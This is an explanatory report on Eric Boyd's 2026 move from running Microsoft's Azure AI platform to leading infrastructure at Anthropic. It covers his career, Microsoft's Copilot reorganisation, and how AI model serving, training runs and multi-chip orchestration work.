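# Eric Boyd's 2026 Move from Microsoft's Azure AI to Anthropic

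## Who is Eric Boyd, and what did he run at Microsoft?

Eric Boyd, who led engineering for Microsoft's AI platform, announced on 7 April 2026 that he had joined Anthropic as head of infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026). He had worked at Microsoft for nearly 17 years and spent the last 11 building the systems that Microsoft and its customers use to run AI models.

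Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code. It is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Other frontier labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Training a model takes weeks or months. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, then continues for as long as anyone uses the product. Both need compute, the field's word for chips, electrical power and data centres. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many simple calculations at once.

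Infrastructure, as in Boyd's new title, covers the systems and software that turn compute into finished training runs and a dependable product. Engineers have to write the software that spreads a job across thousands of GPUs, moves it when a machine breaks, and shares out capacity when too many customers arrive at once. One common measure of how well infrastructure works is uptime, the share of time the service is available.

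Microsoft's main role in the AI business is renting computing power and software to other organisations through its cloud business, Azure, so that they don't need their own data centres. A bank, for example, can pay to use an OpenAI model in its customer-service software through Azure. Boyd's group built and ran the service that made this possible.

### From search advertising to AI

Boyd has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He spent about a decade at Yahoo, where he became vice president of platform engineering, and then ran engineering at Mochi Media, an advertising start-up. Microsoft hired him in 2009 to create a search-advertising team in Silicon Valley, according to *Eric Boyd*, a speaker's biography from MIT Technology Review dated about 2019. In 2011 he moved to Bellevue, near Microsoft's headquarters, to lead development of Bing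 Ads, which sells advertisements beside Microsoft's search results.

Boyd's work on advertising is relevant to running AI services. CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role* reports, citing his LinkedIn profile, that his team built the large serving systems and data analytics behind Bing's paid search ads. A search engine has to choose ads for every query in a fraction of a second, and it loses money whenever the system is down. Serving a language model to millions of people poses some of the same problems, but each answer takes far more computation.

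Boyd took over the AI Platform in 2015. His role grew in 2018, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reorganised the company's engineering. Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, put Boyd in charge of a new team called AI Cognitive Services & Platform. It combined the AI Platform with Azure's machine-learning tools and ready-made AI services, and it absorbed the group of another executive, Joseph Sirosh. Later accounts that say Boyd took over "Azure AI" in 2018 refer to this appointment.

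Accounts of his rank differ. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote when he left that he had become president of the AI Platform in 2015. He did start running the platform that year, but almost certainly not as president. The biography from about 2019, an interview from about the end of 2022 and GeekWire's own report of a reorganisation in January 2025 all give his title as corporate vice president, a less senior rank. If Microsoft did make him a president, it was probably in his last fifteen months there.

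Sources differ only slightly on how long Boyd worked at Microsoft. Thurrott's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft AI Executive* calls him a 16-year veteran, while CRN gives about 17 years and GeekWire nearly 17. These figures are consistent with joining during 2009 and leaving in the spring of 2026, after 16 full years and part of a 17th. CRN also says he spent about nine years at Yahoo, ending in 2008, while the older biography says ten.

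### What the AI Platform did

Before language models became dominant, the group had two main products, which Boyd described in a podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Azure Machine Learning gave customers tools to train and run their own models. Cognitive Services offered finished models for speech, vision and language that customers' software could call over the internet. Boyd said nearly all of it had grown out of something Microsoft needed for itself. For instance, Microsoft used speech recognition to transcribe Teams calls and later sold it to Azure customers.

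The work on OpenAI's models was different because another company had developed the central product. Boyd's group turned those models into products businesses could buy. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *Foundry Gets New Name, Anthropic Models* (DeMichillie, 2026), and Azure supplied the computing power on which OpenAI trained and ran its systems.

The process starts with a trained model, which is essentially an enormous file of numbers. Before anyone can use it, engineers must deploy it, which means loading it onto GPUs with software that takes in requests and returns answers. They then work on making it cheaper and faster to run, because a model new from research may need too many chips for each answer to be worth selling. Boyd told MIT Sloan Management Review that his team worked through the models one at a time, making each as efficient as they could.

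Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service, which it introduced in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Boyd announced the service's general release in Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access to large, advanced AI* (2023). The first models included GPT-3.5 for text, Codex for code and DALL-E 2 for images. The customer's software sends requests to Azure and gets answers back, but the customer never receives the model itself. Azure handles security, billing and the filtering of harmful content. In 2023 developers also had to apply for access and describe their intended use.

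One early customer was CarMax, an American car retailer that wanted a web page for each make, model and year. It used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to summarize customer reviews for those pages. Boyd said in the podcast that CarMax had worked out that the job would otherwise take years.

Microsoft then built a broader AI platform. It opened in November 2023 as Azure AI Studio, became Azure AI Foundry a year later, and has been called Microsoft Foundry since November 2025. DeMichillie, an analyst of Microsoft's products, thought the name changes could make customers doubt that there was a long-term strategy. Foundry sells models from many developers. By November 2025, Microsoft counted more than 11,000 models, most far smaller and more specialised than a frontier lab's. Customers can compare models, direct each request to a suitable one, and build agents, which are programs that use a model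 to carry out multi-step tasks.

Boyd's group also had to keep everything running continuously. Boyd listed failures, failovers (switching work to another machine when one breaks) and load scaling (adding machines as demand rises) among the difficulties. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, ran on the same production service that outside customers rented, and models in Office and Teams ran on Azure Machine Learning. A serious fault could therefore affect Microsoft's products and its customers' at the same time. The group also managed clusters of GPUs for other Microsoft teams, according to *Eric Boyd*, his author page on the company's Azure blog.

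### Claude was a partial exception

Redmond Magazine's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief* described Boyd as someone who already had inside knowledge of Anthropic's systems. According to the article, he had spent several years leading the engineering of the hardware and software that hosted Anthropic's models on Azure. The companies' own documents do not support this account.

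Claude came to Foundry in November 2025, as a preview, less than five months before Boyd changed jobs. It was offered on different terms from OpenAI's models. Microsoft divides Foundry's catalogue into models that it hosts, bills for and sells directly, and models from partners and the wider community. OpenAI's models belong to the first group, along with models from Meta, Mistral and others. Claude was a partner model, which Anthropic hosted and ran while Microsoft supplied the platform, the deployment layer and the billing. On 29 April 2026, one customer asked in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026) which company's rules governed the data, citing Microsoft's documentation that Claude ran on infrastructure managed by Anthropic.

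Azure began hosting Claude on 29 June 2026, the day of Microsoft (2026)'s announcement and almost three months after Boyd joined Anthropic. Anthropic still operates the inference, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, and customers who want the full set of features still have to choose the version Anthropic hosts. Boyd's group may have done some of the preparation for the June release, but while he was at Microsoft it sold access to Claude without hosting it. His long experience of hosting a frontier lab's models came from hosting OpenAI's.

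### "Tech support for OpenAI"

In 2024 Business Insider reported complaints from Microsoft insiders that the company was relying on OpenAI for advances in AI and neglecting its own work. Windows Central's *Microsoft's complicated partnership with OpenAI concerns insiders* quotes one of them, an unnamed former executive: "The former Azure AI is basically just tech support for OpenAI." The executive said that Boyd was in effect maintaining the OpenAI service while the innovation happened elsewhere, and that several older products, including Azure Cognitive Search and the Azure AI Bot Service, were practically dead.

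Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the products still existed and that the company had renamed them or bundled them with others. This was true of search, at least. Azure AI Search was still on sale in January 2026, and DeMichillie lists it among the sources of company data that Foundry's newer tools could use. But Shaw did not address the larger complaint. Microsoft could have kept the products under new names while moving the money and the best engineers elsewhere, though one anonymous former executive's account is weak evidence that it did.

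The complaint's description of the work is close to Boyd's own. He had told MIT Sloan Management Review that Microsoft powered all of OpenAI's infrastructure and brought its products to market, and he named ChatGPT as his proudest moment in AI. The disagreement was over how much that work was worth, though even Business Insider's source conceded that it was a good business strategy.

### Where the group sat in the company

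From 2018, Boyd's group was part of the cloud and AI organisation run by Scott Guthrie, the executive responsible for Azure. For a time, Boyd reported to Guthrie through James Phillips. When Phillips left Microsoft, his groups, including Boyd's, moved to other parts of the company.

The larger change came in January 2025, when Nadella set up CoreAI, an engineering division to build the tools Microsoft and its customers use to make AI applications (Nadella, 2025, *Introducing CoreAI*). Jay Parikh, a former head of engineering at Facebook who had joined Microsoft in October 2024, took charge of it. The AI Platform moved into CoreAI along with the Developer Division, which makes programming tools, and some teams from the office of the chief technology officer. Boyd now reported to Parikh. Guthrie kept the cloud business, so the AI Platform and the cloud it ran on were in separate divisions.

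Boyd was mainly responsible for the software layer: deploying models, serving them, and scheduling work on GPUs. Nothing in Microsoft's descriptions of his job suggests that he built data centres or negotiated for the power to run them. According to Nadella's memo, the team responsible for Microsoft's AI supercomputers came into CoreAI from the chief technology officer's side, and Jason Taylor, whose title covered AI infrastructure, reported to Parikh alongside Boyd. Boyd also did not run Microsoft AI, a separate division under Mustafa Suleyman that develops the company's own models and was responsible for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant until a reorganisation in March 2026.

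It is unclear how many people worked for Boyd. A figure of about 1,500 engineers circulates online, but it deserves little weight, since neither Nadella's memos nor Microsoft's descriptions of the group give a headcount. Microsoft's overall AI revenue and spending give a rough sense of scale, though they cover a much larger business than Boyd's. In October 2024 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company's AI revenue to reach an annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $10 billion by the end of that year, GeekWire reported. Microsoft was also planning to spend $80 billion on data centres for AI in the fiscal year to June 2025.

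Parikh meanwhile assembled his own leadership team. Stewart (2025) found that it included many former Meta executives, in *Leaked Microsoft org chart shows the team Jay Parikh assembled*. Boyd, who had been at Microsoft for more than fifteen years, joined the division with his existing group and stayed for a little over a year.

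## When did Boyd leave, and did the Copilot reorganisation cause it?

Boyd's departure became public on Friday 3 April 2026, when GeekWire reported a farewell message he had posted on LinkedIn. Microsoft had reorganised Copilot, its AI assistant, 17 days earlier, but there is little evidence that this led him to leave. Boyd worked in a different division from the people whose jobs changed, and he was probably already talking to Anthropic when Nadella announced the changes. Turnover in CoreAI, Boyd's own division, is a somewhat better explanation, but neither he nor Microsoft seems to have said publicly why he left.

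### The dates

GeekWire's *Tech Moves*, a column on Seattle-area hirings and departures, gives a date and time for every item, which establishes most of the order of events.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Phil Spencer, the head of Xbox, announces his retirement; Asha Sharma leaves CoreAI for Xbox |
| 12 March | Rajesh Jha, who oversees Windows and Office, announces his retirement |
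| 17 March | Nadella and Suleyman announce the Copilot reorganisation |
| 26 March | Date on a stored copy of a NewsBytes summary that names Anthropic as Boyd's new employer |
| 3 April | GeekWire reports that Boyd is leaving, with his next job undisclosed |
| 7 April | Boyd announces that he has joined Anthropic |
| 8 April | GeekWire reports that Julia Liuson, head of CoreAI's Developer Division, will retire |

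GeekWire's 3 April item on Boyd was a few paragraphs in a longer list, below the news that another Microsoft president, Joy Chik, was retiring. It quoted Boyd's story about one of his children, who at six had to name the three branches of government and listed Microsoft first. Boyd described his years working with language models as the most exciting chapter of his career. He wrote nothing about his plans except that there was "more to come next week".

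That phrase almost certainly places Boyd's farewell post in the week of 30 March, because he announced his new job the following Tuesday. His last working day at Microsoft is not public, but in his post of 7 April, which Thurrott quotes, he said he was joining Anthropic "today".

The NewsBytes summary doesn't fit this sequence. NewsBytes condenses other outlets' stories, so if the date of 26 March is right, another outlet had reported the Anthropic job at least eight days before GeekWire's story, and probably before Boyd had publicly said goodbye to his colleagues. The original report is unidentified, and the later coverage doesn't point to one. GeekWire wrote on 3 April that Boyd had not disclosed his next move. Bloomberg Government attributed the appointment to his LinkedIn post of 7 April, and Thurrott credited GeekWire with the earlier news that he was leaving. If news had leaked that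 a senior Microsoft executive was going to Anthropic, specialist sites would normally have picked it up within hours.

The date on the copy is therefore probably wrong, as dates on stored web pages often are, and NewsBytes probably wrote its summary after Boyd's announcement. GeekWire's item is the earliest report with a reliable date. An earlier leak is still possible, but it would make the reorganisation an even less likely cause, because Boyd would have had only nine days after the memos to arrange a job at Anthropic.

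### What Microsoft changed on 17 March

Microsoft sold Copilot in two main forms. Consumers could use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, while companies could pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Teams and other office software. Suleyman's division was responsible for the consumer version, and Jha's organisation for much of the commercial side.

Jha's retirement made a change possible. In a memo published by Microsoft (2026) on 12 March, he told staff that he would hand over on 1 July after more than 35 years at the company and that four of his executives would now report directly to Nadella. Three of them, Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna, had new roles again within a week.

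Nadella combined the consumer and commercial versions of Copilot on 17 March, in a memo that Microsoft published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had been leading the consumer version under Suleyman, took charge of design, engineering and growth for both. He reported to Nadella, with a secondary reporting line to Suleyman. Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna took responsibility for the Microsoft 365 applications and the underlying Copilot platform. Suleyman gave up the day-to-day leadership of Copilot to build Microsoft's own frontier models and pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. These five became the Copilot Leadership Team and had a few weeks to decide which teams went where.

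Nadella's stated reason for the reorganisation was that AI assistants were moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks, often across several applications. He thought customers would find a single system simpler and more powerful than a collection of separate products. In his own memo, Suleyman argued that people should get the same Copilot at home and at work. He also wanted to give all his energy to models. He wrote that over the next five years, in-house models would improve Microsoft's products and lower the cost of running AI at the scale the company needed.

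Microsoft also needed to simplify its products. Oreskovic (2026), in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot*, cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot, which confused customers.

Copilot's adoption was low for a company with Microsoft's reach. GeekWire reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paying users at the last count before the memos, about 3% of the people using Microsoft's office suite. The same article cited estimates from Statcounter, a web-traffic firm, that Copilot had a low-single-digit share of AI chatbot use worldwide. Moneywise (2026) described Microsoft as losing the adoption race even on its own platform.

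Microsoft's own figures from January were more positive. Daily users of the Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year, and the average Microsoft 365 Copilot user was having twice as many conversations, according to CRN's *Microsoft Reorganizes Copilot Team, Names Jacob Andreou EVP Reporting To CEO Nadella*. Both sets of figures can be right, since use can multiply quickly from a small base. Neither set measures the business Boyd ran on Azure, and the weakness of a consumer chatbot is little evidence of how that business was doing.

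The new arrangement broadly lasted, but the leadership team was less stable. Constantin (2026) reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* that Andreou was overseeing 11,000 people by late June. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, published on 1 October, that Roslansky had announced he would leave at the end of the year.

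### Could the reorganisation have led Boyd to leave?

Boyd has given reasons for joining Anthropic but none for leaving Microsoft. In his announcement, which GeekWire quoted, he praised Anthropic's models and its staff's commitment to their mission. His farewell to Microsoft was warm and included no complaints about Copilot, Suleyman or anything else, though executives rarely complain in farewell posts. Microsoft does not appear to have commented. CRN asked both companies for comment before publishing its article on the move, and the only company statement in the article came from Anthropic's chief technology officer.

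The argument for a connection is therefore circumstantial. Windows Report's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft Azure AI Veteran, Eric Boyd, to Lead Infrastructure Team* mentioned the Copilot changes immediately after Boyd's exit but did not claim that one caused the other. The dates are close, and Boyd had a plausible motive to leave. He had made his name at Microsoft with OpenAI's models, and Nadella was now telling staff that progress on models was "more critical than ever" and promising Suleyman the people and computing power to build Microsoft's own models.

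A week after the memos, Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* reported that Ali Farhadi, until recently chief executive of the Seattle-based Allen Institute for AI, was joining Suleyman's division as a corporate vice president. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella reportedly enters "Founder Mode"*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Suleyman also had his own budget and pay structure, which had caused friction inside Microsoft. The head of a group that mainly served other companies' models might well have concluded that money and prestige were going elsewhere.

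Nobody from CoreAI was on the Copilot Leadership Team, although Suleyman wrote that it would coordinate Microsoft's brand, products, models and "core infrastructure". He probably meant the core infrastructure of Microsoft 365, which Clarke already ran. Boyd or his boss, Jay Parikh, might have taken CoreAI's absence as a slight, but that is less likely.

However, the reorganisation did not obviously change Boyd's job. Neither Nadella nor Suleyman mentioned him or CoreAI in the memos. Boyd did not work for Suleyman. Nadella had placed Boyd under Parikh in January 2025, and there is no sign that this changed before he left. Suleyman, the executive who gave up the most responsibility on 17 March, stayed at Microsoft.

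Anyone at Boyd's level would also have known already that Microsoft was interested in building its own models. The company had shown the first large models in its MAI series in August 2025, though The Decoder noted that they fell short of the competition. It set up Suleyman's superintelligence team that November. If the turn to in-house models bothered Boyd, he had had more than half a year to think about it by the time of the memos. The change also may not have left his group with less to do, because Microsoft's own models would still need infrastructure to run on.

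Boyd started at Anthropic exactly three weeks after the memos. Companies seldom recruit a senior executive that quickly, and the executive also has to resign and hand over a large organisation. Talks with Anthropic had therefore probably begun before 17 March, which weakens the timing as evidence that the reorganisation caused his departure.

This doesn't quite settle the matter. Nadella wrote that he and Suleyman had been working towards the plan for some time, so Boyd might have heard about it in January or February and started looking then. But in that case the three weeks between the announcement and the new job aren't evidence that the reorganisation caused his move, and the theory depends on private conversations that nobody has reported.

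Senior people were also leaving Microsoft often that spring. Between 12 March and 8 April, GeekWire's column listed at least eight other departures of Microsoft executives and managers, including the chief diversity officer, the vice president of energy and a manager in the games business who went to Netflix. With so many departures, for various reasons, it would have been easy to find one within three weeks of the Copilot memos.

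### Changes inside CoreAI

Boyd's own division was losing leaders too. When Nadella formed CoreAI, he named Boyd, Jason Taylor, Julia Liuson and Tim Bozarth to report to Parikh. News of Boyd's and Liuson's departures came five days apart. Sharma had already moved to Xbox in February, when Spencer retired.

Liuson, who ran the Developer Division, had spent 34 years at Microsoft. GeekWire reported that she would work full-time until the end of June and then advise Parikh. Microsoft had not publicly named a replacement. People Matters, citing The Verge, reported in *Another Microsoft executive exits as Julia Liuson steps down after 34 years* that it was unclear whether Microsoft would fold the division more directly into CoreAI under Parikh.

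The reporting lines around Boyd had been changing for some time. Thomas Dohmke, the chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, stepped down in September 2025. GitHub's leaders then reported to CoreAI, and Liuson began overseeing GitHub's revenue, engineering and support. In Boyd's last seven months or so at CoreAI, the group took on this large business, Sharma left, and Liuson was about to leave.

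This explanation has the advantage of concerning the division Boyd worked in and the man he reported to. Boyd had also spent most of his time at Microsoft under other bosses. But the three departures had little in common. Sharma took another job inside Microsoft. Liuson was retiring, and wrote in a memo to staff that she had been considering it for a while. Microsoft said that her decision was planned and that its developer and AI strategy had not changed. Only Boyd went to another company. The departures are therefore poor evidence of a quarrel with Parikh, although an unsettled division may have made an outside offer easier to accept.

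Pressure from the top is another possible reason for Boyd's departure. By May, according to The Next Web, Nadella had spent a year asking Microsoft's leaders to commit to a more demanding culture or leave, and several well-known executives had gone. Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing and had been at Microsoft for 35 years, was leaving. Charlie Bell, who had joined in 2021 to lead 10,000 security staff, now appeared on an internal chart as an engineer with nobody reporting to him. The effort to shrink the workforce had spread well beyond senior managers by 26 October, when Microsoft announced a voluntary exit offer.

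Boyd may have been among those who weighed Nadella's demand and chose to leave, but this is speculation. His next job, running infrastructure for a fast-growing AI company, is also demanding, which doesn't fit that explanation well. He may have left simply because Anthropic's offer was good enough.

### Who took over Boyd's work?

Microsoft does not appear to have publicly named a successor. The obvious candidate is Tina Schuchman, who signed a company blog post on 28 October 2026 as corporate vice president for Foundry, which came out of Boyd's group. She was already a corporate vice president in CoreAI by early June, according to an archived copy of her author page on a Microsoft developer blog.

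Tina Schuchman's job looks narrower than Boyd's. Her profile on Microsoft's Azure website puts her in charge of product and engineering for the Foundry agent platform, which developers use to build, deploy and run AI agents. Boyd's group did similar work, but it also hosted OpenAI's models, ran Azure Machine Learning and managed GPU clusters for other Microsoft teams. The profile mentions none of these other duties. It also doesn't describe her as Boyd's replacement, and her rank is below the one he reportedly held when he left.

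Schuchman also shares her title with Yina Arenas. Microsoft's profile *Yina Arenas*, online in autumn 2026, calls Arenas corporate vice president for Microsoft Foundry and says she helps developers add AI to their applications. Arenas was already using the title in the byline of a Microsoft post on 16 March, the day before the Copilot memos. Boyd was still at the company then, so the title cannot simply be his old post under a new name.

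Schuchman probably took over part of what Boyd ran. The rest may have gone to Arenas, Parikh or managers Microsoft has not named. It is unclear who now leads the engineers who keep OpenAI's models running on Azure.

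## What does Anthropic's head of infrastructure do?

Boyd leads the team that builds and runs the computing systems Anthropic uses to train Claude and serve it to customers. Few details of the job are public. The fullest description is a LinkedIn post by Rahul Patil, Anthropic's chief technology officer, from the day Boyd started. Patil wrote that Boyd would focus "on building and scaling the infrastructure Anthropic needs" for research and product development, CRN reported. Patil also expected Boyd's experience to help the company meet record customer demand.

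Research here means training new models and running the experiments that lead to them. Reporters mostly wrote about the customers. Bloomberg Government, for example, linked the job to the growing use of Anthropic's products. But research uses more computing power than serving customers does. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of it went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Boyd may not divide his time the same way, because a fault that stops thousands of customers from working is usually more urgent than a failed experiment.

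Boyd very probably reports to Patil, although neither man seems to have said so publicly. When Patil joined, Anthropic announced that he would oversee engineering across product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science and security. Patil would report to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, according to New India Abroad's *Rahul Patil made AI brand Anthropic's CTO*.

There is no sign that Boyd's title or duties had changed by December 2026. The latest substantial coverage of him appears to be *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026), which CRN published in July, and Boyd doesn't seem to have described his work in public since April. This lack of news is weak evidence that his role has stayed the same, especially at a company growing this fast. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in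 December 2023, according to Palazzolo's profile of the company for The Information.

### Where the job stops

Obtaining compute is mainly the job of a team under Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, rather than Boyd. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, calls Brown head of compute. In July, Brown appeared at a conference held by the chipmaker AMD to confirm that Anthropic would use AMD's chips on a large scale.

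The compute team is also designing chips. Anthropic confirmed in August that it planned to develop its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Later that month it hired Amir Salek, who had run Google's chip business until 2022. Salek joined the compute team and reports to James Bradbury, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). It is unclear how Bradbury and Brown divide the team's work.

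Data centres are a more common source of confusion. Building them does not appear to be Boyd's job, since Patil didn't mention buildings or power in the statements that reporters quoted, and Boyd's work at Microsoft was mainly on software. Readers could easily think otherwise because several articles about his appointment also mentioned Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres, and Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief* presented the hire as part of that effort. Anthropic has hired other people with data-centre experience. Haranas's list includes Meta's former head of data-centre construction, and *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Google's head of data-centre design joined in October. It is not clear whether either of them works for Boyd.

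The biggest uncertainty is whether Boyd is also responsible for inference. In announcing Patil's appointment, Anthropic listed infrastructure and inference as separate areas. If they are separate teams, Boyd's engineers may provide working clusters of machines while another group writes the software that runs Claude on them. This would be a slightly odd use of Boyd, who spent his last years at Microsoft making other companies' models run efficiently. But the list in the press release may not match Anthropic's team structure, and both teams could report to Boyd.

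The boundary with the compute team is also blurred. At the AMD conference, Brown explained how Anthropic had got Claude's serving software to work on AMD's chips. That software work seems closer to Boyd's job than to buying chips.

Boyd probably has less responsibility for products than he did at Microsoft, where his group ran both Foundry and the systems behind it. Anthropic also has a developer platform, which lets outside programmers send requests to Claude from their own software. Nothing on record puts it under Boyd, and Anthropic listed product engineering separately among Patil's duties. Some systems, such as the databases that store users' conversations, could belong to either infrastructure or product engineering.

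### Following a request to Claude

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to find a bug in some code. Anthropic has not published a full design of its service, but large language model services work in broadly similar ways.

The request first reaches servers that check the customer's account and usage limits. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, because the model takes in and produces only tokens.

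Next, the system chooses where to send the request. Anthropic runs many copies of each model on different types of chip in several companies' clouds. The best choice is usually a copy with spare capacity. For a long conversation, it may be a copy that still has the earlier messages in memory, so it doesn't have to process them again. Some requests have fewer possible destinations. If a customer has chosen the version of Claude that runs on Azure, for instance, the system presumably can't send the request to Google's cloud.

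The chosen machine then handles the request in a batch with others. To produce each token, the chips read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Reading them for a few dozen customers can take almost as long as reading them for one, so a chip that serves a single customer spends much of its time waiting for data. AMD's *Optimizing ATOM and vLLM-ATOM for High-Interactivity Inference* explains that large batches keep the hardware busy and spread the fixed costs but don't suit a user who wants a quick reply. Engineers therefore have to decide how much speed to give up for a lower cost per answer.

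The model produces the answer in two stages. In the first, which engineers call prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The two stages can interfere with each other. If another customer submits a 300-page document, processing it may delay everyone else's next token. A program called a scheduler decides which work goes first. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026), an account of serving a family of large Chinese models, includes the scheduler among the parts the company's engineers had to improve.

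Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split each copy across several chips, which have to combine their partial results for every token. A single broken chip can disable the whole copy.

When this happens, monitoring software stops sending requests to that copy and directs them to others. Moving a half-finished answer is harder than moving a new request, because the broken machine held the model's working memory of the conversation. Another copy has to process the prompt and the partial answer again, or the programmer gets an error message and has to retry. Failover also requires spare machines. If every copy is busy, requests from the broken one have to wait, so customers may notice even a small fault when compute is short.

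### A training run can stop all at once

Requests from different customers are mostly independent, so a fault in one place needn't affect the rest, but a training run is a single job that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Each chip works on part of the model or data. The chips then exchange results, update the model's parameters and start the next step together. If one chip is slow, the others wait, and if one fails, the whole run can stop.

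Failures that are rare for one chip become routine in a large group. Suppose each chip, along with its share of the power supply and cabling, fails once every five years on average. Something would then break about every four hours in a run on 10,000 chips, and about every 26 minutes in a run on 100,000.

Engineers limit the damage by regularly saving a copy of the run, called a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine with a spare and continue from the last checkpoint. If they save every half hour, a failure wastes an average of 15 minutes of work, or 2,500 chip-hours in the 10,000-chip run, plus the time needed to restart. That schedule wouldn't work well with 100,000 chips, because the run would often fail before it reached the next checkpoint. The engineers would have to save much more often or find a way to continue without the broken machine.

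Reliability means different things in the two halves of Boyd's job, serving customers and supporting research. Customers mostly need some working copy of Claude to be available whenever they send a request, while researchers need a very large group of machines to keep working together, or to recover quickly after a failure. Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. Moving machines from research to customers when demand is high may shorten customers' waits, but it can also delay the next model.

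### Why several kinds of chip make this harder

Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. All of them spend most of their time on matrix multiplication (multiplying and adding large tables of numbers), but they do it differently. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* groups TPUs and Trainium as systolic-array chips, which pass numbers through a fixed grid of small calculating units, each passing its result to the next. GPUs have many processors that are more general-purpose, and programmers can direct them more freely.

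Each chip family also has its own programming tools. The most important software is kernels, small programs that each carry out a specific calculation on a specific chip. A kernel that is fast on an Nvidia GPU may be slow on an AMD one, and it won't run on a TPU at all. Chips can also round numbers slightly differently, so engineers have to check that Claude gives equally good answers on each.

Once a model runs on a chip, engineers still have to make it run efficiently. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM tuned an open model, MiniMax M3, for AMD's MI355X chip. In a test with 32 simultaneous requests, they raised each chip's output from 109 to 342 tokens a second. A company that stopped at the first working version would have needed about three times as many chips for the same traffic. This was one test of one model, and the starting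 point was an early version, so engineers shouldn't expect to triple the output of a service they have already tuned. But much smaller gains are valuable to Anthropic, which, Peake notes, runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips alone.

The work also starts again when the model changes. AMD engineers who adapted training software for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another open model, found that several features of its design broke assumptions in the standard code. A company with four families of chips may have to solve such problems separately for each family.

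AI now does much of this work. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Brown told the AMD conference that his team had expected the move to AMD's chips to be a big project. Instead, one engineer set Claude to work over a weekend on equipment AMD had supplied. By Monday the model was running, and its performance had improved throughout the weekend.

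Anthropic gave more detail in November, probably about the same work. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, cut the job from as much as 12 months to about three days and wrote nearly all the kernels. The three days covered prompt processing for one model, but not decode or the testing and monitoring a service needs before customers can depend on it. Even so, adding a new type of chip now takes far less time. Boyd's team may now find it harder to run a mixed collection of machines well than to write the code for each kind.

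### The orchestration layer

Anthropic uses four kinds of chip and several clouds, so it needs a way to decide where each workload runs. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that does this. The software matches workloads to chips across the cloud providers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic told investors that this lowered its costs and made it less dependent on any one supplier.

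One type of chip might be best for processing long prompts and another for a large training run. If a provider has a fault or raises its prices, Anthropic can move some of the work. It is unclear whether the system directs individual requests as they arrive or assigns whole groups of machines to a task for days at a time. Forlini calls it an "intelligent router of sorts", which fits the first better, but the word "workloads" could cover both.

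A prospectus is partly a sales document, and Anthropic had good reason to present the system as hard for competitors to copy. The company would face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the software surely exists and does roughly what the company describes, but it is harder for outsiders to judge how well it works.

Boyd can't take much credit for creating the system. Anthropic wrote that it took years to build, and he had worked there for less than seven months when the company filed its S-1. His team probably runs and extends at least part of it, though the compute and inference teams must also be closely involved.

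### What carries over from Azure?

Much of Boyd's experience is directly useful in this job. Serving OpenAI's models on Azure posed many of the same problems, and he has already had to divide scarce machines between colleagues and paying customers.

Boyd has less obvious experience with the chips. Azure relied mainly on Nvidia, and it doesn't rent out TPUs or Trainium, which belong to its two largest competitors. Microsoft tried AMD's MI300X but dropped AMD after that generation because of unreliable memory and poor software, according to SemiAnalysis. Boyd may have learned something from that about the risks of adding a second supplier, but it isn't the same as running one model on four families of chips at once.

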